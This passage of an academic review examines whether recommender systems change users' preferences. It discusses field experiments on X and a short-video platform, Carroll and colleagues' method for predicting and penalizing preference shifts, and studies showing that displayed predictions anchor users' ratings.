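Switching the algorithm on made people use X more and moved their opinions to the right. After seven weeks, 25.2% of these users considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who had stayed on the chronological feed. They were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and gave higher priority to issues that Republicans emphasize, such as immigration and crime.

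The shift was 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21) on an index that combined all the questions about policy and current events. If opinions follow a bell curve, that would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. The algorithm had no detectable effect on which party people identified with, or on affective polarization, the gap between their feelings toward their own party and toward the other one.

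Switching the algorithm off did not reverse the effect. Participants who moved to the chronological feed ended up with almost the same opinions as those who kept the algorithm, with a difference of only 0.017 standard deviations on the combined index. This experiment had three times as many participants as the other, so a small sample is unlikely to explain the result.

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the effect lasted because of the accounts people followed. They recorded what both feeds would show the same users. News outlets supplied 26.7% of posts in the chronological feed but only 11.3% in the algorithmic one, while political activists supplied 21.5% and 27.3%. People who had the algorithm switched on began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. The share of posts from conservative accounts in these users' chronological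 feeds was 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of users who had never switched. People who had the algorithm switched off mostly kept following the same accounts.

This could explain why Guess and colleagues found no effect in their study of Facebook and Instagram. It would also explain why, as Gauthier and colleagues note, people who left Facebook for an experiment in 2018 became less polarized, because they lost the posts from accounts they followed as well as the algorithm. But leaving Facebook removes so many other things that the result is weak evidence about the recommender.

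Defenders of the demand-side explanation can reasonably reply that the researchers compared two groups who had chosen different feeds for themselves, rather than switching the algorithm on and later off for the same people. The chronological users were slightly older and better educated, and more of them used X for serious news. Adjusting for these differences did not change the results, but the groups may have differed in ways nobody measured, such as how much they liked to control what they saw. Perhaps the algorithm never had much influence on the people who were content with the default.

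Even so, the first experiment is hard to explain if recommenders only follow what users already want. The researchers assigned the feeds at random, and one feed changed people's opinions relative to the other. Existing preferences may still explain whose opinions changed. The effect seemed to come from Republicans and independents, who were already more open to conservative messages, although the sample was too small to be sure.

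The experiment also doesn't show that training on user responses was responsible. The algorithm favoured posts with far more likes and comments, as a system trained on engagement would. But its conservative tilt could have come from choices the company made, and Gauthier and colleagues say their results depend on the preferences of the platform's owner.

As Gauthier and colleagues describe it, an experiment by Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in people's X feeds. This changed affective polarization, whereas X's own algorithm had no detectable effect on it. A feed can therefore change how people feel about the other party if it is rearranged to do so, but that is a stronger treatment than the feeds platforms normally serve.

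### A sleep reminder that kept people up

The field experiment with the longest follow-up is about viewing habits rather than politics. In the spring of 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms asked 28 celebrities to record short videos telling viewers to go to bed. For a random tenth of its users, it ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for about a week, or until one had appeared in the user's feed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compares 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

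The campaign backfired. During the campaign week, the group with the boost used the app 14.75% more at night than the control group, and 2.18% more overall. Only 18% of the group with the boost saw a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. Eight weeks after the campaign, the group with the boost was still using the app 3.6% more at night. The effect on total use was about 1% for six weeks, then faded until it was undetectable.

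Luo and colleagues think the recommender had underestimated how much some people would enjoy celebrity videos. Because it rarely showed them any, it got little evidence that could correct the mistake until the campaign supplied it. In the weeks that followed, the platform recommended more videos about games, anime and sport, which tended to appeal to the same people as celebrity content, and fewer about cars and books. Viewing of live streams, which this recommender didn't select, stayed the same.

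If they are right, the recommender was following existing demand. But it could follow only the demand that appeared in its data, and its earlier recommendations had determined what could appear there. The users' viewing log from before the campaign was therefore a poor guide to what they would watch, even though their tastes had not changed.

Habit formation is another possible explanation. Using something today can make a person want to use it more tomorrow, so people who stayed up late with their phones for a week may have become used to it. Luo and colleagues reject habit as the main explanation because it would lead people to repeat their old viewing patterns rather than shift their mix of content across 38 categories.

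That argument is not decisive, because both things could have happened. The shifts in content were also small. Games had the largest relative increase during the campaign week, but they started at 3.92% of recommendations and gained only about one recommended video in 660. Changes that small seem unlikely to produce 15% more viewing at night.

Luo and colleagues also credit better recommendations within each category, since users watched a larger share of what the feed offered in almost every category. But the figures would look the same if users had become more inclined to keep watching. Habit could also explain why the effect lasted longer at night than over the whole day, although the recommender takes the time of day into account and might have learned what works at night.

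The recommended share of celebrity content reportedly rose most for users who had previously seen a moderate amount of it. This supports the explanation that the recommender was learning what users already wanted, since it had the most to learn about these users, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. A cleaner test would stop the recommender from learning from the campaign for half of the users. If those users still consumed more celebrity content in the following weeks, the recommender's learning could not be the reason.

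### What a change in clicks can show

These experiments measured different things, and most did so while a recommender was still running. The table includes Aridor and colleagues' MovieLens experiment for comparison. An attitude here means an evaluation people report in a survey, such as whether they find an investigation acceptable.

| Study | Sample and length | What the researchers measured | When they measured it |
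|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues | 125 viewing histories, 60 videos after the bots diverged | Exposure | While the recommender was running |
| Liu and colleagues | 8,883 people, about 23 minutes | Choices, attitudes, self-reported learning | Attitudes right after the session |
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram users during the 2020 US election | Exposure, time spent, attitudes | With the algorithmic feed switched off |
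| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm switched on | 1,206 people, 7 weeks | Exposure, attitudes, accounts followed | With the algorithm still on |
| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm switched off | 3,759 people, 7 weeks | Exposure, attitudes, accounts followed | After 7 weeks without the algorithm |
| Luo and colleagues | 200,000 people, about a week plus 8 weeks of follow-up | Exposure, viewing time | After the boost ended, with the recommender still on |
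| Aridor and colleagues | About 1,000 people, 6 months | Beliefs about films, films watched | With recommendations still on |

None of these studies measured preferences in the strict sense, which would require giving people the same options and the same information after the recommender was removed. The X experiment came closest by measuring attitudes, but those could have changed because beliefs changed. Someone who sees more posts about crime may conclude that crime is rising and rank it as a higher priority without caring any more about safety. Aridor and colleagues did ask about beliefs, but their model assumed that tastes were fixed.

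A change in clicks is even weaker evidence. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the menu alone could explain the change in what people chose. In the sleep campaign, the platform recorded longer viewing at 2 a.m., which Luo and colleagues interpret as demand that the recommender had missed. But a woman who watches until 3 a.m. may wish she had gone to sleep at midnight. If she were asked at noon to choose that night's feed, she might choose one that stops. The log records only what she did at night. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they have no measure of users' well-being.

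In the X experiment, people who had the algorithm switched on used X more but were no more satisfied with their lives. The extra use may still have been worthwhile to them, since seven weeks of a different feed might do little for anyone's overall satisfaction. But the result means that higher engagement alone isn't evidence that they were getting more of what they wanted.

The demand-side explanation also relies on clicks. Hosseinmardi and colleagues find that people choose more partisan videos than the recommender would pick for them, and infer that people prefer those videos. But some viewers might say, if asked, that they would like to watch fewer. The finding would still show that the recommender wasn't pushing them toward more partisan videos in that moment, but it would not show that they were getting what they wanted.

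### Slow change

Most of the results in favour of the demand-side explanation are null results over minutes or weeks. How much they reveal about years depends on how quickly small changes in opinion fade. Suppose that a feed moves someone's opinion by 0.0005 a day on a scale from 0 to 1, and that a fraction $f$ of the accumulated shift fades each day. After $t$ days, the total shift is

$$\frac{0.0005}{f}\left[\,1-(1-f)^t\,\right].$$

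If 1% fades each day, the shift reaches 0.019 after seven weeks and never exceeds 0.05. If only 0.1% fades each day, the shift reaches 0.024 after seven weeks, 0.15 after a year, and eventually approaches 0.5, which is half the width of the scale. An experiment as sensitive as Liu and colleagues' could easily miss both shifts at seven weeks. Even if it detected them, it could hardly distinguish the shift that stays trivial from the one that becomes very large.

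Comparing users at a single moment can even suggest the opposite of what happens to each user over time. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated shoppers and music listeners, using records from Amazon and the music service Last.fm. At the end of the simulation, people who relied more on recommendations had consumed a wider variety of items than people who relied on them less. But when the researchers held that reliance fixed and followed the same people over time, each person consumed a narrower variety, whichever type of recommender they used. The result depends on the researchers' rules for how people pick items, and it concerns consumption rather than preference.

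Averages can also hide large changes in a small share of users. If a recommender moved 1% of its users by 0.5 on Liu and colleagues' scale and left the rest alone, the average would move by 0.005, which none of their experiments could detect. YouTube has more than 2.1 billion monthly users, so 1% of them would be over 20 million people.

These arguments show only that slow change is possible. They also assume that the recommender keeps pushing users in the same direction. The bot study gives some reason to doubt that YouTube does this, since the sidebar quickly adjusted when viewers turned to moderate videos, and its recommendations were milder than what heavy partisans chose for themselves. A steady push toward the extremes should also raise radical viewing on average, but the studies that followed real users for months found no such rise. Together, these findings are fairly strong evidence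 against drift toward political extremes on YouTube since 2019. They are weaker evidence about other platforms, and they hardly bear on tastes that political studies don't measure, such as a liking for short videos or late nights.

Researchers could learn more by building on the X experiment, which began with people who had not been using the algorithmic feed. They could give half of such a group that feed for a year, then take it away and reset the accounts everyone follows to each person's original list. Any difference that remained between the two halves some weeks later would have to be in what people believed or wanted.

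## The case for predicting preference shifts and penalizing them

A year-long experiment is too slow for a company that updates its recommender every few weeks, and it exposes people to the influence it is supposed to measure. Carroll, Russell and colleagues want platforms to predict the influence instead. Before releasing a new policy, a platform would use its existing logs to estimate how that policy would change people's preferences. It would then train the policy to keep the predicted changes close to ones it has some reason to trust.

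Since every recommender influences its users, a company that chooses a policy also chooses how to influence them. Ordinary training assigns no value to that influence, so a system that completely replaced a user's tastes would score well if the user kept clicking.

*Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), a short first version of the paper, also gives two reasons for not simply recommending myopic training: it limits what a system can do, and it still lets the system shift preferences. This matters in practice because most deployed recommenders were still myopic in 2024, according to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024).

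### Inferring preferences from choices

In the model, a user at step $t$ has a preference vector $u_t$, which is a list of $d$ numbers, and every item has a vector $x$ of the same length. The user sees a slate $s_t$, the set of items on offer, and picks one of them, $x_t$. Its value to the user is

$$\hat r_t(u_t) = u_t^{\top} x_t,$$

the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists. Carroll and colleagues call this value engagement, although a platform can't observe it. The platform sees only the slates and the choices.

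In the experiments, each vector has two numbers and a length of one, so it is a direction on a circle. An item's value is 1 if it points the same way as the user's preferences, 0 if it is at right angles to them, and −1 if it points the opposite way.

The preference vector is part of a larger hidden state, $z_t$, which also contains everything else that affects how the user will change, such as what he expects the feed to show him next. The state changes after every slate, by a rule the platform doesn't know.

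To work back from choices to preferences, the platform has to assume a choice model, a formula for how people with given preferences choose. Carroll and colleagues use a standard one from economics, the conditional logit:

$$P(x_t = x \mid s_t, u_t) \;\propto\; P(s_t = x)\, e^{\beta\, x^{\top} u_t}.$$

Here $P(s_t = x)$ is the share of the slate's items that are of type $x$, and $\beta$ sets how consistently the user picks what he values. Suppose half the slate is cooking videos, which he values at 1, and half is quiz clips, which he values at 0. He picks cooking 73% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 98% of the time with $\beta = 4$.

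A neural network then learns how preferences change. It reads a user's past slates and choices and outputs a belief about his next preferences, in the form of a probability for each possible $u_{t+1}$. The choice model converts that belief into a prediction of what he will pick from the next slate:

$$P(x_{t+1} \mid s_{0:t+1}, x_{0:t}) = \sum_{u_{t+1}} P(x_{t+1} \mid u_{t+1}, s_{t+1})\, P(u_{t+1} \mid s_{0:t}, x_{0:t}),$$

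where the subscript $0{:}t$ means everything from step 0 to step $t$. Training adjusts the network until these predictions fit the choices in the log. The network never sees a preference. But it can only predict choices by way of preferences, so if slates change what people like, it has to learn how.

### Simulating a policy before its release

Suppose the log covers a man's first $T$ interactions with the current policy $\pi$, and the platform wants to predict what he would prefer at a later step $H$ under a new policy $\pi'$. The simulation runs as follows.

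1. The network reads his history and outputs a belief about his next preferences.
2. The new policy $\pi'$ reads the same history and produces a slate.
3. The program draws a choice at random from the network's prediction for that slate.
4. It adds the slate and the simulated choice to the history and goes back to step 1, until it reaches step $H$.

The program repeats the run many times and averages the results. If it does this for every user, the platform gets a forecast for its population under a policy that no real person has used.

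This forecast starts from users whom the current recommender has already influenced. If their preferences have moved to an extreme, the forecast will miss that change. Carroll and colleagues therefore train two more networks. One estimates a user's initial preferences from his later choices. The other starts from that estimate and predicts how his preferences would have developed if a different policy had served him from the beginning. The penalty depends on this second forecast because the penalty compares a policy's effect on a user with the effect a trusted policy would have had on the same user. The second forecast was also the less accurate one in the experiments.

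### Safe shifts and the penalty

Carroll and colleagues ask designers to list some changes of preference they are willing to trust, called safe shifts, and to treat large departures from these as a reason to investigate. They do not try to define a harmful change. Because the list will never be complete, they accept that the method will sometimes penalize a harmless policy.

They offer two baselines. The first is the user's initial preferences, $u_0$, so any change counts as a departure. They call this baseline very crude, since people change their tastes all the time without harm.

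The second is natural preference shifts. Ideally these would be the changes a person would go through if he could look at all the content and decide what to watch, with no recommender narrowing it down. Nobody can do that, so the paper substitutes a feed that shows items at random. $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$ denotes the preferences a user would have at step $t$ after such a feed.

The distance between a policy's effect and a safe shift is

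$$D(u^{\pi}, u^{\text{safe}}) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[(x_t^{\pi})^{\top} u_t^{\pi} - (x_t^{\pi})^{\top} u_t^{\text{safe}}\right],$$

where $x_t^{\pi}$ is the item the user picks under policy $\pi$, $u_t^{\pi}$ is what he prefers by then, $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ is what he would have preferred under the baseline, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over chance. Suppose a feed has turned a cooking fan into a follower of political commentary. If he now values each commentary video at 0.9, and would have valued it at 0.1 had his tastes stayed the same, then every such video adds 0.8 to the distance.

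This measure detects a change in preferences only through the items the person picks, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. If his preferences moved from 90° to 150° on the circle and he picked items at 120°, he would value them equally before and after, and the distance would be zero. It can also be negative. Carroll and colleagues say that designers could easily substitute another measure.

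The penalized objective subtracts both distances from total engagement:

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[\hat r_t(u_t^{\pi})\right] - \nu_1 D(u^{\pi}, u_0) - \nu_2 D(u^{\pi}, u^{\text{rnd}}),$$

with $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ setting the size of each penalty. After collecting terms and rescaling, this becomes

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[(x_t^{\pi})^{\top}\left(u_t^{\pi} + w_0\,u_0 + w_{\text{rnd}}\,u_t^{\text{rnd}}\right)\right],$$

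where $w_0$ and $w_{\text{rnd}}$ are the rescaled weights on the two baselines. The experiments set both to 1, which corresponds to $\nu_1 = \nu_2 = 1/3$ in the first version. So the system serves three versions of the same person at once: the one he has become, the one he was at the start, and the one he would have become with a random feed.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* points out that the random-feed term is close to the path-specific objective of Farquhar and colleagues. Their objective gives no credit for clicks that result from changed preferences. Carroll and colleagues still count those clicks in one of their objective's three terms, so changing the user's preferences still increases the total if it raises that term by more than it lowers the other two combined.

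### A simulation in which manipulation pays

To check the method, the researchers needed to know users' true preferences, which no real log contains, so they simulated users. The simulated users' preferences started around 130° on the circle, with a standard deviation of 20°. The consistency $\beta$ depended on where a user's preferences lay, with a peak of 1 at 80° and a peak of 4 at 270°.

These peaks are attractor points, because people who choose more consistently get more value from the same feed. With an even mix of content, the choice model gives an average value per choice of about 0.45 to a user at 80° and about 0.86 to a user at 270°. A system trained on total engagement is therefore rewarded for moving people to 270°, even though that is much further from where they began. Carroll and colleagues built in this incentive deliberately, and they note that not every real setting would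 reward manipulation.

The simulated users' preferences change according to an economic theory by Bernheim and colleagues, in which people drift toward preferences that are convenient to have. Each user expects future slates to contain a larger share of whatever is most common in the current one. After a slate that is 60% cooking and 40% quizzes, for example, he expects 77% cooking. He then tends to adopt preferences that such slates would satisfy, though he also gives weight to his current preferences.

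The researchers generated 10,000 ten-step histories and trained the networks on 7,500 of them. In the first comparison, they used the true rules instead of the learned networks, so that any failure would be due to the penalty and not to bad forecasts.

With a random feed, most users drifted toward 80°. Long-horizon training without a penalty concentrated them at 270°, and myopic training moved them in the same direction, but less far. The table gives average totals per user. Engagement is the value of the chosen items under the preferences the user had at the time, and the next two columns give the value of the same items under each baseline. Small differences in the sums are due to rounding.

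| Policy | Engagement | Value under initial preferences | Value under random-feed preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Long-horizon training without a penalty got the most engagement from items that users would, on balance, have disliked with their original tastes. Adding the penalty gave it the highest sum of the four.

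The penalty also cut engagement by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this slight, but a company funded by advertising would probably disagree. The penalized long-horizon policy even got less engagement than the unpenalized myopic one. A company might prefer the penalized myopic policy, which beat the unpenalized myopic one in every column. However, Carroll and colleagues regard its behaviour as somewhat arbitrary because it pursues the penalized objective only one step at a time.

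The last row is also odd because the items were worth 6.21 by the users' initial preferences but only 5.28 by their current ones. This policy was serving their old tastes better than their new ones, the sort of outcome that worried Kasirzadeh and Evans.

The penalized policies were also trained on this same sum, so their high scores show that the training worked, but not that it was good for users. Carroll and colleagues defend the sum as a hedge. They argue that nobody knows the right value of a change in preferences, but that it should not be zero, as current systems assume.

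The penalized long-horizon policy still ranks first of the four under other weights, as long as each baseline has a weight above about 0.23 when engagement has a weight of 1. This would not persuade a critic who thinks that neither initial tastes nor random-feed tastes have anything to do with a user's interests, since every version of the sum relies on them.

### When the forecasts come from the learned model

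A real platform would not know the true rules for how users' preferences change, so it would have to train its policy on users simulated by an imperfect model and then judge the result with that same model. Carroll and colleagues tested these two steps separately for long-horizon policies.

Training on the learned model worked well. On the "true" users, the penalized policy had a sum of 15.52 and the unpenalized one 3.36. The penalty reduced engagement by only 14% this time (5.48 against 6.40), partly because learning from an imperfect model had made the unpenalized policy worse at raising engagement.

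Judging policies with the learned model was less reliable, and the errors made manipulative policies look safer than they were. The model estimated a sum of 8.91 for the unpenalized policy from the first comparison, when the true figure was 6.33, and 7.17 instead of 3.36 for the one trained in simulation. For the first policy, it also got the sign of the random-feed column wrong, estimating 2.05 instead of −1.09. A designer relying on that estimate would have concluded that users with natural preferences would like items they would in fact dislike.

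Carroll and colleagues stress that the learned model still ranked the policies correctly. It placed both penalized policies far above both unpenalized ones, but it swapped the two penalized policies, whose true scores were close. Its errors of 2.6 and 3.8 points are about as large as the true gap of 3.4 between myopic and long-horizon training without a penalty, so the model might detect extreme manipulation but miss the difference between moderate and strong influence. The paper gives no learned-model scores for myopic policies that would settle this.

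The errors probably occurred because none of the training histories came from anything like a manipulative policy. Half came from a recommender that picked types of slate at random, and the other half from one that showed an even mix of content 80% of the time. The random-feed baseline was easy to estimate because much of the data came from something close to a random feed.

Commercial logs are unlikely to contain many random recommendations. *Understanding or Manipulation* (Zhu, Qin and colleagues, 2022) points out that these can annoy users and cost the platform money. Carroll and colleagues hope that real logs will make up for this by covering many different recommendation policies.

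### What the choice model can get wrong

Suppose a man picks cooking clips over quiz clips 80% of the time when a slate has equal numbers of both. If $\beta$ is 1, cooking must be worth 1.39 more to him than quizzes. If $\beta$ is 4, it is worth only 0.35 more. The same clicks fit a strong preference that he acts on erratically or a weak one that he acts on consistently, so the platform has to assume a value for $\beta$.

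Carroll and colleagues reply that some assumption of this kind is almost unavoidable. Methods exist for learning hidden states and choice rules together, but the standard one requires that the hidden states change linearly and that the number of hidden variables is known, and neither is likely to be true of real people. Carroll and colleagues also point out that the earlier simulations had to assume much more, namely the entire rule by which preferences change.

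The network was tested with incorrect values of $\beta$, which made its choice model wrong. It still estimated preferences nearly as well as a method that knew the true rules by which preferences change, though larger errors in $\beta$ made its estimates worse. Its predictions of choices also got worse as the errors grew. A platform can observe choices, so it could compare several choice models and keep the one that predicts them best.

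That check fails when two models predict equally well. Carroll and colleagues concede that different beliefs about a user's preferences can imply the same choices. Their network still learned the correct beliefs. They attribute this to the form they gave its output, a mixture of a few bell curves around the circle. That form suited the simulated users, but nobody knows what form would suit real users.

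Real choices also depend on things the formula leaves out. Zhu and colleagues describe comparison bias, in which people are more likely to pick an item if the same list contains a similar but worse one. In their simulations, algorithms that accounted for how items in a list affect one another got more clicks, but a smaller share of their clicks went to items the simulated users had initially favoured. Under a conditional logit model, the extra clicks would count as evidence of what people like.

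A person may also want several things at once. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) separates short-term wants from goals, identity and values, and reviews evidence that these can conflict. A vector fitted to the next choice will mostly capture short-term wants. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their notion of preferences explains behaviour in the moment but is poorly suited to long-term preferences.

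They also expect real preference changes to depend on people's beliefs about the world, which their simulated users don't have. If a man starts picking cooking videos because he learned from a recommendation that good ones exist, the network may record a new taste for cooking. The recommender would then be penalized for informing him.

### No test on real users

No published study appears to have applied this method to interaction data from real users. Carroll and colleagues designed it for such data, and the network needs only slates and choices. But they call their work a first step in an idealized setting and say they can't guarantee that the results would hold outside it.

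In the closest later work, Zhu and colleagues compared recommendation algorithms in four simulations, two with hand-written users and two with users modelled on data. Each simulated user scored every item individually before receiving recommendations. Afterwards, the researchers measured how far those scores had moved and what share of clicks went to the user's original favourites. Algorithms that got more clicks tended to shift preferences more, as did algorithms that used a user's recent behaviour. Algorithms also manipulated more when their training data came from a more manipulative recommender. These results support the worry behind the penalty, but the study did not test Carroll and colleagues' forecasts or their objective.

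*An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) uses real commercial data, Amazon book ratings. Its measure, Barrier-to-Exit, is about how hard it is for users to change their preferences, and does not predict what an unreleased policy would do.

Another objection, from Curmei and colleagues, is that the simulated users have little basis in psychology. Carroll and colleagues adopted Bernheim's theory without discussing whether people choose convenient preferences when they use a recommender. This objection weakens the test more than the method, which learns from data how preferences change, but the test is the only evidence that the method works.

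According to *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024), the two main ways to model changing preferences are to learn the rule for how they change from data or to take it from existing literature. Curmei and colleagues do the second. They start from an effect that psychologists have found in experiments, write it as an equation, simulate it, and ask whether the predictions are plausible. They leave the last step, comparing the predictions with data from a working platform, to others.

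One of their three models covers the mere-exposure effect. In one experiment supporting this effect, people viewed images of invented products, and each additional viewing raised their ratings of a product's proportions by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. The increase was only 0.03 points when the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was.

Another model is based on operant conditioning, in which people do more of what turns out better than they expected. If $\sigma_t$ is the user's surprise, positive for an item that beat his expectations and negative for one that fell short, his preferences change by

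$$u_{t+1} - u_t = \gamma\,|\sigma_t|\left(\operatorname{sgn}(\sigma_t)\,x_t - u_t\right),$$

where $\gamma$ sets the speed and $\operatorname{sgn}(\sigma_t)$ is $+1$ or $-1$. A good surprise moves him toward the item and a bad one moves him away. In simulation, a recommender that always shows the predicted favourite makes the user keener until his expectations catch up. Then a slight disappointment turns him against the item, the recommender keeps showing it, and he ends up bored with everything before the cycle restarts. Curmei and colleagues know of no psychological evidence for such cycles, so they think it especially important to check this model against real data.

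The third model covers hedonic adaptation, the tendency of pleasure to return to its usual level. Preferences drift back to a fixed personal baseline $\bar u$ regardless of what the feed shows, according to $u_{t+1} - u_t = \gamma(\bar u - u_t)$.

Curmei and colleagues' simulations also support Carroll and colleagues' case for measuring preference shifts directly. They built a recommender that shows only items in the direction the user's tastes have just been moving. With users who follow the mere-exposure model, it achieved both more engagement and more varied consumption than a standard recommender that gives the best possible trade-off between the two when tastes are fixed. A company that tracked only engagement and diversity would therefore choose the recommender that deliberately shifts its users' preferences.

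### Is a random feed natural?

Under the same psychological models, the choice of baseline matters a great deal. With mere exposure, a random feed moves a person's tastes toward the middle of the catalogue, because each item shifts them slightly in a different direction. If each item shifts his tastes a tenth of the way toward itself, ten random items remove on average about 65% of a strong taste for jazz. If the random feed is the baseline, a jazz fan's "natural" state is to have no particular taste, and a recommender that kept playing him jazz would be penalized.

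Comparing him with his initial preferences would avoid that mistake, but that baseline fails under hedonic adaptation. In that case the feed doesn't affect anyone's tastes, so a random feed is the right comparison and the distance from it is zero. Yet a user whose tastes are returning to normal after a brief craze moves away from his initial preferences, and the objective rewards the recommender for continuing to serve the craze. This gives some support to using both baselines, as Carroll and colleagues do, though it also means that at least one will often be wrong.

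A random feed has practical problems too. It still reflects what creators have uploaded, and creators respond to what earlier recommenders promoted. Real people would also soon stop using it, but the simulated users had to pick something from every slate. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic and suggest adding an option to pick nothing.

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, think that penalizing the wrong kind of shift is a promising idea but that with random slates "the execution is lacking". They object mainly that no such baseline can distinguish a welcome change from an unwelcome one. For example, one of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them. If a recommender gave him a taste for mushroom recipes, he would be grateful, even though his preferences would then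 be far from both his initial ones and those he would have developed with a random feed.

They argue that a recommender needs to learn people's meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about what they themselves like. It could describe the likely effect of its recommendations and ask for consent, much as film classification warns viewers before they watch. It could also show users what it thinks they like and let them correct it.

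Carroll and colleagues' framework allows for this, because they present their baselines as preliminary and use them to flag changes for further investigation. If someone asked to acquire a taste for mushrooms, that change could be added to his list of safe shifts. But Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a recommender could also try to change the user's meta-preferences, and he would then approve of how it had changed him.

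## Whether ratings remain reliable after the system has influenced the rater

Asking people whether they approve of a system is a weak check on it if the system can influence their answer, and star ratings and thumbs-up buttons have the same weakness. Adomavicius and colleagues use the term "preference pollution" for one form of this influence, in which a recommendation someone saw before watching a film affects the rating they give it afterwards. Designers usually assume this doesn't happen. They treat the later rating as an accurate measure of how much the person liked the film, use it to check the system's prediction, and train the next version on it.

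### Ratings that follow the displayed prediction

*Is seeing believing?* (Cosley et al., 2003) tested whether displayed predictions influence users' ratings on MovieLens. In one experiment, users re-rated films while the site displayed a "predicted" rating, which the researchers had sometimes set one point above or below the user's earlier rating. About 60% of re-ratings were consistent with the original, and the share rose when the site displayed an accurate prediction, according to Sami's lecture notes *Explanations and Interface Variations* (2009). When the prediction was altered, new ratings shifted toward it. Some users switched from a negative rating to a positive one or the reverse, according to *Good ratings gone bad* (Innovations Report). Ratings also shifted toward the displayed prediction when users rated films for the first time.

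These users rated films from memory, so someone who only half remembered a film might reasonably have taken the prediction as a hint. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, removed that explanation by having people rate something they had just watched or read. An earlier workshop paper by the same team, *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, describes three experiments in detail.

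In the first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it from 1 to 5 stars. Most of them also saw an invented prediction of either 1.5 or 4.5 stars. Among people who saw the prediction before the episode, those shown 4.5 gave an average rating of 3.48 and those shown 1.5 gave 2.78, a gap of 0.71 standard deviations. People who saw no prediction gave an average of 3.22.

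Other participants saw the number only after the episode had ended, and the gap was about as large (3.43 against 2.88). The number could therefore influence their ratings while they were choosing an answer, without affecting how they experienced the show. But when the researchers described the recommender as an early version with tentative predictions, the gap shrank to 0.25 stars, which could have been chance.

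The second experiment used a real recommender, which predicted how much each of 197 people would like a show they had never seen. The researchers showed people the true prediction, the prediction raised or lowered by 1.5 stars, or no prediction. People rated the show 0.40 stars above the true prediction after seeing a raised one and 0.12 stars below it after seeing a lowered one, while seeing the true prediction made no difference.

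In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes after the researchers had altered the predicted ratings by up to 1.5 stars. People's ratings moved by about 0.35 stars for each star of change in the prediction. Adomavicius and colleagues give this as the general figure in their later review, but the two television experiments imply a smaller effect. In those, a three-star difference in the displayed prediction produced differences of 0.70 and 0.52 stars in people's ratings, or roughly 0.2 stars for each star.

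The displayed rating affected more than the ratings participants gave, which might have been careless because nothing was at stake in the laboratory. The review describes further experiments in which people named their own price for digital songs. Raising the displayed rating by one star raised the price they were willing to pay by almost 20%, even when they had to listen to a sample first. It is unclear whether the effect lasted beyond the session, since few researchers have looked for the bias even a day later.

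### From a biased rating to a biased recommender

These results fit a simple rule. Let $q$ be the rating a person would give with no prediction on the screen, $p$ the displayed prediction, and $a$ the strength of the pull. The rating that enters the log is

$$r = q + a\,(p - q).$$

Suppose a site shows a man a prediction that he will give a joke 4.5 stars, when he would otherwise have given it 3. If his rating moves toward the prediction by a fraction $a$ = 0.35 of the gap, he gives it about 3.5. The recorded rating overstates how much he likes such jokes. It also makes the prediction look more accurate than it was, because the recorded error is about 1 star instead of 1.5. A recommender that predicts each person's taste from the ratings of similar people will then carry part of the overstatement into its predictions for others.

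The bias also helps people who manipulate ratings. If a seller floods a site with false five-star ratings, the displayed prediction goes up. Honest buyers' ratings would normally bring it back down, but seeing the inflated prediction raises their ratings too. The MovieLens researchers concluded that such a system would take longer to correct itself than people had expected.

*Longitudinal Impact of Preference Biases on Recommender Systems' Performance* reports simulations in which biased ratings made predictions less accurate over time, and made what users consumed less relevant to them and less diverse. Large biases did disproportionately more harm than small ones, and the harm was greatest for items that were unpopular or had little to distinguish them.

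### Attempts to remove the bias

If a platform knew $a$, it could solve the equation for the unbiased rating:

$$q = \frac{r - a\,p}{1 - a}.$$

An $a$ of 0.35 recovers the original opinion of 3 stars for the man who gave the joke 3.5 after seeing 4.5. But people differ in how strongly they follow the displayed prediction. In the joke experiment, the correlation between the alteration and the rating averaged 0.37 across participants but ranged from −0.27 to 0.87. If this man ignores displayed predictions, his true opinion is 3.5 stars and the correction introduces an error. If his $a$ is 0.7, his true opinion is about 1.2 stars.

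A platform can't estimate $a$ from old ratings alone, because when they agree with the predictions that users saw, the predictions may have been good or the users may have followed them. This probably explains why *Longitudinal Impact of Preference Biases* found that relying solely on historical ratings is unlikely to remove the bias. A platform could estimate the average pull by hiding or altering the predictions shown to a random group of users, but it would need many ratings from each person to estimate individual differences.

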